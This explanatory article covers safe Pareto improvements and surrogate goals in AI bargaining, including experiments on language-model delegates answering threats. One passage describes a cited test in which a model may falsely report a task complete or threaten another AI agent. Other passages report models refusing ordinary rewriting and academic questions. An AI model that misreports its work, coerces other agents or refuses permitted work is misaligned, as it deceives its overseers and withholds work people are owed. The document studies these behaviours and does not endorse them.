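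Pointless threats identify delegates that give in to anything phrased as a threat. Such a model will treat threats about burned money just like threats about rumours, and so seem to have a surrogate goal. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to original ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. For example, if a character demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, the other character probably has some reason to mind the bread.

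Some models had the opposite problem and hardly ever gave in. Such a model already treats both kinds of threat alike by refusing them, so a surrogate goal is trivial to implement in it. The researchers therefore gave all the models longer instructions, which told them to ignore threats that would not hurt the user, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants, and to give in to severe and credible ones, such as a kidnapper's demand for $50,000. These instructions partly determined how often the models gave in, so the rates are poor evidence of how the models would respond to threats in ordinary use.

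### Comparing two rates

A model may answer the same scenario differently each time, so the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. If a model without the surrogate goal gives in to the threat of rumours 30% of the time, it should give in to the threat of burned money 30% of the time once it has the goal. They measured failure as the squared difference between these two probabilities, averaged over all scenarios.

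Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. Two delegates that both give in exactly 30% of the time would typically seem to differ by about 14 percentage points, and squaring makes every such accident count as a failure. The researchers correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the chance variation. If x and y are the observed rates and n is the number of answers, the corrected estimate for one scenario is

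(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(n − 1).

Suppose a model gives in to the rumours 6 times out of 20 and to the burned money 8 times out of 20. The squared difference is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.024, so the estimate is −0.014. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate must be able to fall below zero to be right on average. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

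### Prompting, translating and fine-tuning

The simplest method is a single prompt placed before the ordinary instructions. It explains the purpose of surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat a threatener who would burn $1,000 exactly like one who would spend $1,000 on harming the user, and to disregard the goal in every other situation. The prompt then gives labelled examples. "I'll burn my money if you don't do as I say" is a surrogate threat, but a letter containing $1,000 that has caught fire is not a threat.

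This gives the model conflicting instructions. The ordinary ones are to ignore threats that don't harm the user, and their examples include someone who threatens to waste his own resources. The extra prompt overrides these instructions, but the model still has to work out how it would have answered a threat that nobody made.

The three-step method divides up the work:

1. The model checks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own banknotes.
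2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener would spend the same sum on a more natural threat. It leaves everything else alone, including any sign that the threatener is bluffing.
3. The model answers the rewritten text, following only the ordinary instructions.

In the researchers' example for the second step, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless his publisher spends more on promotion. In the rewritten version, he threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost him $500,000.

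Each step runs in a separate context, so the model that decides whether to give in receives only a threat to spread rumours, not the original message. Other rule-following delegates may refuse because the original threat is harmless, but this model doesn't have that information. The principal could still switch off the translation, so a threatener would need some assurance that it is running.

The separation should also limit side effects, since text without a surrogate threat needs no rewriting and the model can answer it as usual. But Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether a model could do as well by working through the three steps in one context, so their results don't show how much of the method's success comes from the separation.

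The remaining method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. This is difficult because no single answer is correct. If the untrained model gives in to an original threat 2 times out of 10, then 2 in 10 training examples for the matching surrogate threat should also show it giving in. In one version, the researchers reused the model's answers to original threats as the desired answers to surrogate ones, so the model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumours. This worked surprisingly well. In another version, GPT-4 wrote answers that discussed the surrogate goal openly, and the researchers discarded some of them until the proportions were right.

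The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32. GPT-3.5's own answers were better training data than those of the more capable GPT-4. They also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to do only the rewriting in the three-step method.

Unlike fine-tuning, the three-step method doesn't require measuring how often the model gives in, because the unmodified model carries out the last step. A developer who switched to a newer model could keep the same procedure, whereas a fine-tuned delegate would need new training data.

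### How the delegates behaved

Fine-tuning gave the closest match between surrogate and original threats, with the three-step method close behind. The single prompt did much worse.

| Method | Match between surrogate and original threats | Answers to original threats | Pointless threats | Typical shift when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, immediate answer | Poor | Changed | Varied between models | Over 10 points |
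| Single prompt, written reasoning first | Poor | Changed | Varied between models | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Best | No detectable change | Generally good | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | Good | 1–5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning outperformed the three-step method, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. On GPT-3.5, the only fine-tuned model, the three-step method produced usable answers for 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to do the rewriting. This step requires it to compose a threat, which may be why it refused. If it refuses mainly when the threat is nasty, the remaining 55 scenarios are the milder ones. A delegate that refused to do the rewriting in practice would have no proper answer to a surrogate threat, and a threatener who noticed this would go back to the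 original threat.

A serious drawback of the single prompt is that it changes how the delegate responds to original threats. Threateners who overlook or doubt the surrogate goal will still make original threats, and any change in how the delegate responds to these threats leads to either more executed threats against the principal or more concessions.

The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might be burned but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. The model chooses between an action that would save the money and one that serves some other purpose. A delegate with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its principal's resources campaigning against an art installation. The fine-tuned models, which matched best on threats, changed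 their choices more in these scenarios than models that had only the single prompt and reasoned before answering. So a developer can't judge a surrogate goal only by how the delegate responds to threats.

The researchers also tested whether the methods damaged general ability, using samples of 570 academic questions and 350 mathematics problems and a full set of 164 programming problems. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did as well as before. But GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

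Those statements were meant to test whether a surrogate goal changes a model's other values. The three-step method did not change the models' agreement with them, and the single prompt changed it slightly. But this is weak evidence that a model's values stay intact, because only 197 of the 2,200 statements received a valid answer from every combination of model and method, and 45 of those 197 concerned willingness to defer to experts.

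### How close a match has to be

A gap of 3 percentage points could be enough to make a surrogate goal fail. In the running example, a delegate that gives in to half of all original threats must give in to at least 48.7% of threats against the platinum sphere. If it gave in to only 47%, a threatener who knew the rate would return to the original threat, and the principal's expected loss would rise from 15 to 65. If it gave in to 53%, the principal would lose only 0.9 more through concessions.

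The squared difference penalises these two errors equally, but a principal should prefer a delegate that errs towards giving in, or offer a bigger discount. Cutting the cost of the sphere to about 7.7 would make up for a shortfall of 3 points. The experiment had no discount, so any known shortfall would lead a threatener to prefer the original target to the surrogate. Real threateners will rarely know a delegate's rates this precisely, unless they can run many copies of the same model.

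An average can also hide a large failure. An average squared difference of 0.001 could come from a gap of 3 points in every scenario, or from a gap of 32 points in one scenario and a perfect match in 100 others. A threatener who could choose its demand and setting would look for the scenario with the large gap.

### From one reply to a negotiation

The scenarios make translation easier than it would be in practice. David's scenario mentions the rumours and their price before ScamCo calls, so the model rewriting the threat already knows what to put in place of the burned money. Outside an experiment, a stranger might threaten to burn $10,000 without hinting at what else he could have done with it. The delegate would then have to guess the most effective way to spend $10,000 against its principal, and the threatener might guess differently.

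Every scenario also ends after a single decision about whether to give in. In a longer negotiation, a three-step delegate that believed it was facing rumours might plead with ScamCo not to spread them. Someone would then have to translate its replies back into talk of burned money and keep both versions of the conversation consistent across messages. An agent that could read its own mailbox would soon find the original message.

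The surrogate goal is also narrow. Some models at first took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers specified that the threatener must literally burn banknotes. One pointless threat they suggested was to move the money to an abandoned account, where it would be lost. The delegate should give in to a threat to burn banknotes as often as to an original threat, but never to a threat to move the money to an abandoned account, although the threatener would lose the same amount either way. A threatener with no banknotes to burn could therefore threaten only the original goal.

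Most importantly, no threatener took part. The threats were fixed texts, so the experiment shows how delegates respond to a surrogate threat, but not whether anyone would choose to make one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract from a delegate with each kind of threat. Researchers have begun to study language models in the threatener's role. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a test in which a model needs a piece of work from another AI agent, Atlas, which politely declines. The model can report failure, report the task as complete, or press Atlas harder, with the pressure graded on a nine-level scale that goes up to threats. If Atlas had a surrogate goal and the model knew about it, a similar test could show whether the model threatened the surrogate goal instead.

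### Current models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the money-burning experiment with current models. Current models might follow the single prompt better because they are far more capable, but among the older models, general capability did not predict how well a model followed it. Models that refuse to give in to any threat might also be a problem for a repeat. The newer models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never chose a concession.

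Recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk instead concerns whether models reason well about surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements. The Center's April 2026 agenda proposes tests of models' behavior and understanding. A model fails a behavior test if, for example, it helps a user make an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, or overlooks such an improvement where it would clearly help. It fails a test of understanding if it misidentifies examples after reading an explanation of the idea, or treats questions that divide experts as settled.

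The center wants to start with simple conversations, then test negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and then simulated diplomacy and nuclear crises. It is looking only for unambiguous mistakes, because a model can have legitimate reasons to decline a safe Pareto improvement. Broader attempts to change how models bargain could also backfire, for instance by making them delay helpful commitments. The center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small share of high-stakes prompts, and does not know how far findings about today's models will apply to later ones.

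So far the evidence is informal. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk report anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with a lot of background material, though useful for some tasks. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to test models for such behavior and gives rough criteria for an unambiguous failure. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center has posted a brief report on its first evaluations, which concern models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but has too few people to move quickly.

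Poor reasoning of this kind would not stop a developer from building a three-step delegate, because the model that answers the threat doesn't have to reason about surrogate goals. Such reasoning would do more damage in a model that advises a principal on which commitments to make or that designs the delegate.

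## Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Two countries about to fight over a province could both do better by giving it to whichever would have won and sparing their armies. But neither knows who would win, and each may refuse any settlement that gives it less than it expects from fighting. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, changes how they bargain so that each does at least as well as it would have otherwise, however the bargaining would have gone. They therefore don't have to agree on what to expect.

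*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) formalized the idea. In its model, delegates play a game on behalf of their principals. A game consists of the strategies available to each side and the utility each side gets from every combination of strategies. The principals trust their delegates' judgment more than their own, so by default they tell the delegates to play as well as they can. But the principals can also agree to have the delegates play a changed game, in which some strategies are ruled out and the outcomes have different utilities.

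Call the original game Γ and the changed game Γ′. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the delegates would reach in Γ, and let u stand for the principals' own utilities, which stay the same whatever the delegates' instructions say. Then Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

with certainty for every principal. It is a strict SPI if some principal also has a chance of doing better. The principals don't have to know what Π(Γ) is. They only need to know enough about how play in one game relates to play in the other.

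### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. The table gives the payoffs from Oesterheld and Conitzer. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

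| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country appoints a commission to decide for it. Both commissions will want an army, but it is unclear whether each will demand or yield. The game has one equilibrium in which Aliceland demands and Bobbesia yields, another in which they do the reverse, and a third in which each demands a quarter of the time. Game theorists have no generally accepted way to choose among equilibria, and if both commissions demand because each expects the other to yield, the countries go to war.

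The countries may be unable to settle the matter themselves. Suppose each believes that its own commission will win the desert nine times in ten and end up at war otherwise. Each then expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from leaving the decision to the commissions. No agreement can give both countries 1.5, because their payoffs never add up to more than 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose instead to forbid the commissions from raising armies, and to reward them as if conflicting demands without armies were as bad as war.

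| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs that guide the commissions without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The proof that this is an SPI uses two assumptions about the delegates. The elimination assumption is that delegates never use strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some other strategy whatever the other side does, and that removing these strategies from the game wouldn't change how delegates play. The isomorphism assumption is that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way.

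1. In the original game, having no army is worse than having one, whatever the other country does. By the elimination assumption, the commissions play as if they could only demand or yield with an army.
2. The commissions' payoffs in what remains of the original game are the same as in the changed game. By the isomorphism assumption, a commission that would have demanded the desert with an army demands it without one, and a commission that would have yielded still yields.
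3. If only one commission would have demanded the desert, or neither, the countries get exactly what they would have got before. If both would have demanded it, each country gets 1 instead of −3.
4. So neither country can do worse, and both do better if there would have been a war.

Nobody had to predict which equilibrium the commissions would play, because the probabilities affect only how much the countries gain. If each commission makes a demand with probability 1/4, war breaks out one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The two overconfident countries, which could not agree on any settlement, would each expect a payoff of 1.9 under the new instructions instead of 1.5.

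The artificial payoffs are essential. If the countries banned armies but left the commissions with the countries' real payoffs, demanding would be better for each commission whatever the other did. Both would always demand, and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but it isn't a safe improvement, because a country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2.

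### Outcome correspondence

Steps 1 and 2 each link the outcome of one game to the outcome of another, a link Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence. It is a claim of the form "if the delegates would reach outcome a in Γ, they would reach one of the outcomes in the set Φ(a) in Γ′". The set may contain one outcome or several, and if it is empty, the delegates would never reach a. If Γ corresponds to a second game and the second to a third, then Γ also corresponds to the third. The proof uses this to connect the original game to the changed one.

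Their central theorem is that Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some outcome correspondence between them pairs every outcome of Γ only with outcomes of Γ′ that are at least as good for every principal. Showing that a change is safe therefore requires justifying a claim about how the delegates' play in one game relates to their play in the other, but it doesn't require predicting exactly what they would do in either.

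Two games are isomorphic if their strategies can be matched so that each player's utilities in one game are a positive multiple of its utilities in the other, plus a constant. For example, multiplying all of Aliceland's payoffs by ten produces an isomorphic game and doesn't change what its commission should do. Some games can be matched with themselves in several ways. In rock–paper–scissors, rock can be matched with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. If every matching had to hold, a player who plays rock would also have to play paper, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that play in the two games corresponds under at least one matching. They prove that if one matching makes every player at least as well off, all of them do.

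The two assumptions don't contradict each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by imagining that each delegate has a book with one page for every possible game structure, and that each page lists a strategy. A delegate removes the dominated strategies, finds the page for the game that remains and plays the strategy listed there. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions, whether the listed strategies are good or bad.

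Real delegates may not satisfy these assumptions. The elimination assumption becomes implausible if delegates can make further commitments of their own or will meet again, because a strategy that would be dominated in a single encounter can then make sense. The isomorphism assumption implies that only a game's payoffs affect how delegates play it, but as Schelling pointed out, people often coordinate by what the options are called. A commission that is averse to war might demand the desert more readily when it risks only a diplomatic row, even if its contract penalizes the row and war equally. The money-burning experiment of Oesterheld and colleagues partly tests this, and only some of their methods made language models treat harmless and harmful threats nearly alike.

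### Conditional instructions

If Aliceland told its commission not to raise an army, Bobbesia could send its own army and collect 5. Each country therefore has to make its instruction depend on the other's. In a two-player game, both players can submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, play the changed game; otherwise, hold the other side to the lowest payoff you can force on it." Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can be the result of an equilibrium between such programs, provided that each principal would have got at least that minimum by default. This shows that an SPI can be stable once both sides have adopted it, but not that each side would choose to adopt it.

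In 1974, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a version of the idea that agents could be given new preferences so that they will cooperate, and the sociologist Werner Raub developed it in 1990. Both considered the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player tells a delegate to prefer cooperating if the other delegate cooperates, and defecting if it defects. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, and neither player gains by giving its delegate more selfish preferences, because the other delegate would respond by defecting.

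Oesterheld and Conitzer see this work as closer to conditional programs than to SPIs. Sen and Raub changed preferences to make a commitment, whereas the commissions' new payoffs are meant to keep the bargaining unchanged once the armies are gone. Raub also assumed that everyone knows how the original game would end. That assumption is reasonable in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Demand Game, where the countries don't know the outcome in advance.

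### Surrogate goals as approximate SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides. Each commission fears a harmless clash of demands the way it would have feared war, just as the delegate in the running example fears a platinum sphere. An ordinary surrogate goal changes only one side's preferences.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also study these one-sided, or unilateral, SPIs. In their example, two players each send a robot to work on project 1 or project 2, and the robots do better if they choose the same one. Both robots need a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 2 can guard the resource or share it freely, and robot 1 can try to steal it or use it properly. Stealing is always better for player 1, so player 2 has its robot guard the resource, which makes both robots less efficient. The table gives the payoffs as Sauerberg and Oesterheld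 print them, with player 1's first.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Robot 1 steals, robot 2 guards | Robot 1 is honest, robot 2 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

If player 1 can bind its robot to be honest, player 2's robot has no reason to guard the resource, and both players do better whichever projects the robots choose. But honesty changes how much player 1 cares about the choice of project, so the robots might settle on different projects. To prevent this, player 1 tells its robot to choose as if its payoffs were still 4, 1, 1 and 2. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so its robot faces the same choice as before and needs no new instructions.

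Player 1 could get more by committing its robot to honest work on project 1. Robot 2 would have to follow, and player 1 would be sure of 5. But player 2 would then get 3 when it might have got 4 by default, and it may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to experiments in which people turn down unfair offers even though refusing costs them money. Baumann had a similar reason for wanting surrogate goals to leave threateners no worse off.

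The surrogate goal in the running example has almost the same effect as an SPI, since concessions stay the same and carrying out the threat no longer hurts the principal. But the discount that makes the sphere attractive to the threatener also changes the threatener's possible payoffs from 30, 0 and −10 to 30, 0 and −9. Multiplying by one constant and adding another can't turn the first set into the second, so the isomorphism assumption doesn't apply and the threatener may behave a little differently.

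A surrogate goal may expose the principal to slightly larger demands and a few new threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk allows for the small increase in demands and calls the surrogate goal an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

Without a discount, the two games match exactly, but the threatener has no reason to prefer threatening the sphere. Even with a discount, the elimination assumption does not guarantee that the threatener will drop the original threat. If the delegate treats both threats alike, threatening the sphere is better for the threatener only when the delegate refuses. When the delegate gives in, both threats bring in 30, so the original threat is not strictly dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that assuming delegates also drop strategies that are never better and sometimes worse leads to contradictions. In some games, removing such strategies in different orders leaves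 different outcomes, so the assumption would imply that the delegates are certain to reach each of them, which is impossible.

### What safety rules out

The Demand Game happens to contain a harmless outcome that can stand in for war. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider principals who can create such outcomes. The delegates choose between tokens that have no effect in themselves. The principals agree in advance which real outcome, or lottery between real outcomes, each combination of tokens will produce, and then carry it out. For example, the countries could tell their commissions to play as usual, but agree that both countries will yield if both commissions demand. If principals can do this, an SPI exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome or lottery.

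Principals who insist on a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) sometimes forgo a better deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game in which the delegates might end up at payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each principal gets 2 on average. The game also allows 3 each, but no SPI can achieve this, because whichever principal would have got 4 would lose 1. Principals who agree about the odds should take the 3, because an SPI is useful mainly when they can't agree on them.

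### Promises that others can check

Artificial utilities, like surrogate goals, are hard to make credible. In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that use only promises an observer can check afterwards. The principals can then play the game themselves, according to their real interests.

The simplest promise is disarmament, a commitment not to use certain strategies. In a version of the robot example with no choice of project, stealing and guarding give player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2, whereas honesty and sharing give each player 4. Player 1 only has to promise that its robot won't steal, and anyone who sees a theft will know that player 1 broke its promise.

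In a token game, the parties write down strategies, reveal them at the same time, and carry out what they agreed to do for that combination. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's tokens, these have no artificial utilities, so the parties care only about what the tokens will lead to. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending a navy, and if both send navies, they fight. They could agree to let one country control the whole passage, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. But each expects to get nearly 5 by default, and the two payoffs never add up to more than 7, so no single deal will satisfy both.

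| Strategies written down | Payoffs if the countries acted on them | Payoffs in the token game | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% chance of joint control; 40% each for control of the whole passage |
| Only A sends a navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | A has a two-thirds chance of the whole passage, B one-third |
| Only B sends a navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | B has a two-thirds chance, A one-third |
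| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Even chance of war or joint control |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries should play it as they would have played the real one, and neither can do worse. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their own formula gives −4, which an even chance of war would produce.)

When both countries choose their navies, they still fight half the time. They are playing for their own interests, so a clash must stay proportionately as bad as before, or they would bargain differently. In the Demand Game, by contrast, the countries can abolish war because their commissions want to avoid something that doesn't hurt the countries.

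The same restriction means that token games can't help in many disputes. An outcome's payoffs must stay the same in the token game if no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If a rule that multiplies every payoff by one number and adds another leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged. In the Demand Game, no agreement improves on payoffs of 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, so these must stay the same, and so must the −3 for war. In the running example, nothing improves on the concession or the absence of a threat, so a token game can't reduce the 100 either.

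*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games by letting the players destroy utility, transfer it to each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider that depend on the tokens. In the paper's experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

An outside contract could make a safe Pareto improvement possible in the Demand Game, if the payoffs can be treated as money. Suppose that when both countries choose to demand, they send no armies, get 1 each and pay an insurer 3.75 each. In every other case, the insurer pays each country 0.25. Every payoff is then 0.25 higher than in the original game, so that both demanding gives each country −2.75 instead of −3. The countries should therefore play as before and always be better off. The insurer breaks even if both demand one time in 16.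 But someone has to estimate how often both will demand, which isn't necessary when the countries use delegates.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can prove what they would have done by default, for instance because they had planned to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all players can do this, they can agree to replace any outcome with a better one, without assuming anything about how similar games are played. But the proof has to concern a choice that the player can't adjust, because a country that knew war would be replaced by an outcome with a payoff of 1 would have an incentive to claim that it had always meant to demand the desert.

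### Simulated conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines SPIs more broadly, without requiring delegates or a changed game. An SPI is any rule f that turns the parties' original strategies p into new strategies f(p) and leaves every party at least as well off as under p, for every p in a stated class. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the class contains every way of playing the original game that fits their two assumptions.

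One such rule is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result instead of fighting. This is a type of renegotiation, in which parties whose demands turn out to be incompatible look for a less destructive way to settle the dispute. The center names as possible historical precedents single combat and counting coup, a practice among peoples of the North American Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy. It acknowledges that both differ from SPIs in important ways.

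The two AIs that dispute a resource worth 100 would each lose 10 by fighting. In a real war, the winner ends up with 90 and the loser with −10. In a simulated war, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, so each is better off by 10 than in a real war, whoever wins.

This gain is safe only if the AIs go on bargaining as if they would still lose 10 by failing to agree. Suppose one AI has a 58% chance of winning. It expects 48 from a real war, so it accepts an equal split. If it took into account that the war would only be simulated, it would expect 58 and refuse the split. The other AI would then expect 42, although it would have got 50 without the simulation.

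The simulation also has to be accurate, which would require each side to supply information about its own strength. Fearon argued that states have a reason to misrepresent this information. The loser must also honour the result. If the simulation reliably shows who would win, the loser has no reason to fight, because it would lose a further 10. But if the simulation only picks a winner at random according to the odds, an AI with a 42% chance of winning that loses the draw could expect 32 from starting a real war, compared with 0 from honouring the result.

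### Inferring improvements from other assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, generalize the method to anyone who can choose which game others will play, such as a friend of the players or an auction designer. The chooser may care about only one player's payoff, and may have beliefs about play that go beyond the two original assumptions. Each belief rules out some combinations of outcomes across games, and one game is a safe improvement on another if it does better in every combination that remains. This is a form of dominance reasoning, with the remaining combinations as the possible states of the world.

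One of their additional assumptions concerns pairs of games like these, in which both players most want to coordinate on the risky option but might choose the safe one.

| | Both risky | Only player 1 risky | Only player 2 risky | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Game B | 9, 8 | 1, 3 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every change from game A to game B makes the risky option more attractive or the safe one less so. It seems reasonable to infer that a player who would take the risk in A would also take it in B, while one who would play safe in A might do either. But this inference is too weak to show that either game is a safe improvement on the other. If both players would have played safe in A, one of them might take the risk alone in B, and their payoffs would fall from 7 each to 1 and 3, or to 4 and 1.

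### How hard SPIs are to find

Several of the theorems concern how quickly a computer can find these improvements. Many of the problems are NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Others can be solved in polynomial time, so they usually remain manageable as games get larger.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find an SPI by restricting delegates' strategies and changing their utilities | NP-complete |
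| Find one when principals can also create tokens that stand for any lottery | Polynomial time, if they know which outcomes are possible |
| Find a disarmament SPI | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given disarmament is an SPI | As hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure |
| Find a token game without artificial utilities, using lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Find an SPI when all players can prove what they would have done | Polynomial time |
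| Decide whether one game is a safe improvement on another, given arbitrary assumptions about play | co-NP-complete |

The last problem is co-NP-complete. A single consistent way of playing the games in which the supposed improvement does worse refutes it, but proving it safe may require ruling out all such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) show that the task becomes manageable when the assumptions are max-closed. This means that the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that, whenever an assumption allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair consisting of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions have this property, as does the one about risky and safe options. With such assumptions, a computer can find every safe improvement in a given list of games by repeatedly combining outcome correspondences.

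For delegates with changed utilities, the difficulty of finding a safe Pareto improvement depends mostly on the number of undominated strategies. If a game has m strategies and l of them are undominated, the search takes on the order of m^l steps. The Demand Game has eight strategies, counting both countries', and four are undominated, so the search takes about 4,000 steps. With 100 strategies, 20 of them undominated, the same bound is 10^40. Principals who already know which outcome they fear can often skip this search, since they need only a harmless outcome to replace it and a way to make their delegates dread the replacement as much as the original.

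## Whether each side would accept a safe Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement leaves each party at least as well off as it would have been under its original strategy. But a party that knows about the improvement may choose a different strategy, much as a driver with full insurance may take less care. Vojtěch Kovařík raised this objection in 2021. If conflict becomes less harmful, principals have a reason to send more aggressive delegates, and the other side may foresee this and refuse the improvement. The problem arises even when no agent values harm for its own sake.

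### The caravan and the bandits

In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravan carries goods worth $10 through a forest. Bandits can leave it alone and forage, or ambush it and demand a share. Each side spends $1 on food, unless the bandits forage. If the caravan gives in to an ambush, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the rest, so each ends up with 3. If it resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, and each ends up with −2.

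Suppose the bandits could instead come unarmed, and the caravan would respond as if they had weapons. If the caravan gives in, no goods are lost in the commotion, and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps all its goods, and the bandits lose only the cost of their food. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

| Merchant's orders | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
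| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whichever orders the caravan has, both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed. Disarming is therefore a safe improvement as long as the orders stay the same. But disarming gives the merchant a reason to change them, because giving in is better by 5 when the bandits are armed and resisting is better by 5 when they aren't. In the table's only equilibrium, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan resists. This leaves the bandits with −1, compared with the 3 they got before disarming was an option.

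If the bandits can take up farming for a payoff of 1, they will, and the merchant will keep the full 9. This is a good outcome if they are bandits. But suppose they are rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and live off what they collect from caravans. Once the rangers leave to farm, a caravan that sets out gets −1, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0. Each side used to get 3, but now the merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1.

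With these payoffs, a caravan that treats all bandits alike earns more by resisting when more than half of them are unarmed. If merchants copy whichever caravans earn the most, resistance will then spread without anyone planning the change of orders.

The bandits may therefore refuse to disarm. If they can visibly commit to keeping their weapons, the merchant will order the caravan to give in, and the bandits will get 3 instead of −1. If the parties meet repeatedly, the bandits can do better by coming unarmed as long as the caravan gives in, and rearming if it starts to resist. Each side then gets 4 every time, because the merchant would lose more if the bandits rearmed than it could gain by resisting once.

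### Bargaining as if the improvement did not exist

One reply to Kovařík was that the caravan can make the improvement on its own. It can commit itself to treating toy guns like real ones, so that anyone hit by a toy dart lies down until the robbery is over, and the caravan resists toy guns exactly as often as real ones. Bandits who keep their real guns are no worse off than before. (The reply was meant only for threats, where the bandits have no use for the injuries themselves.)

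But the merchant could keep this promise by resisting toy guns and real guns alike, which is why the bandits did badly in the table. The bandits need a stronger promise, that the merchant will work out which orders would be best if only real guns existed and then follow those orders against toy guns as well. In the example, those orders are to give in, so the bandits get 4. Both sides of the discussion agreed that bandits should disarm only in return for the stronger promise.

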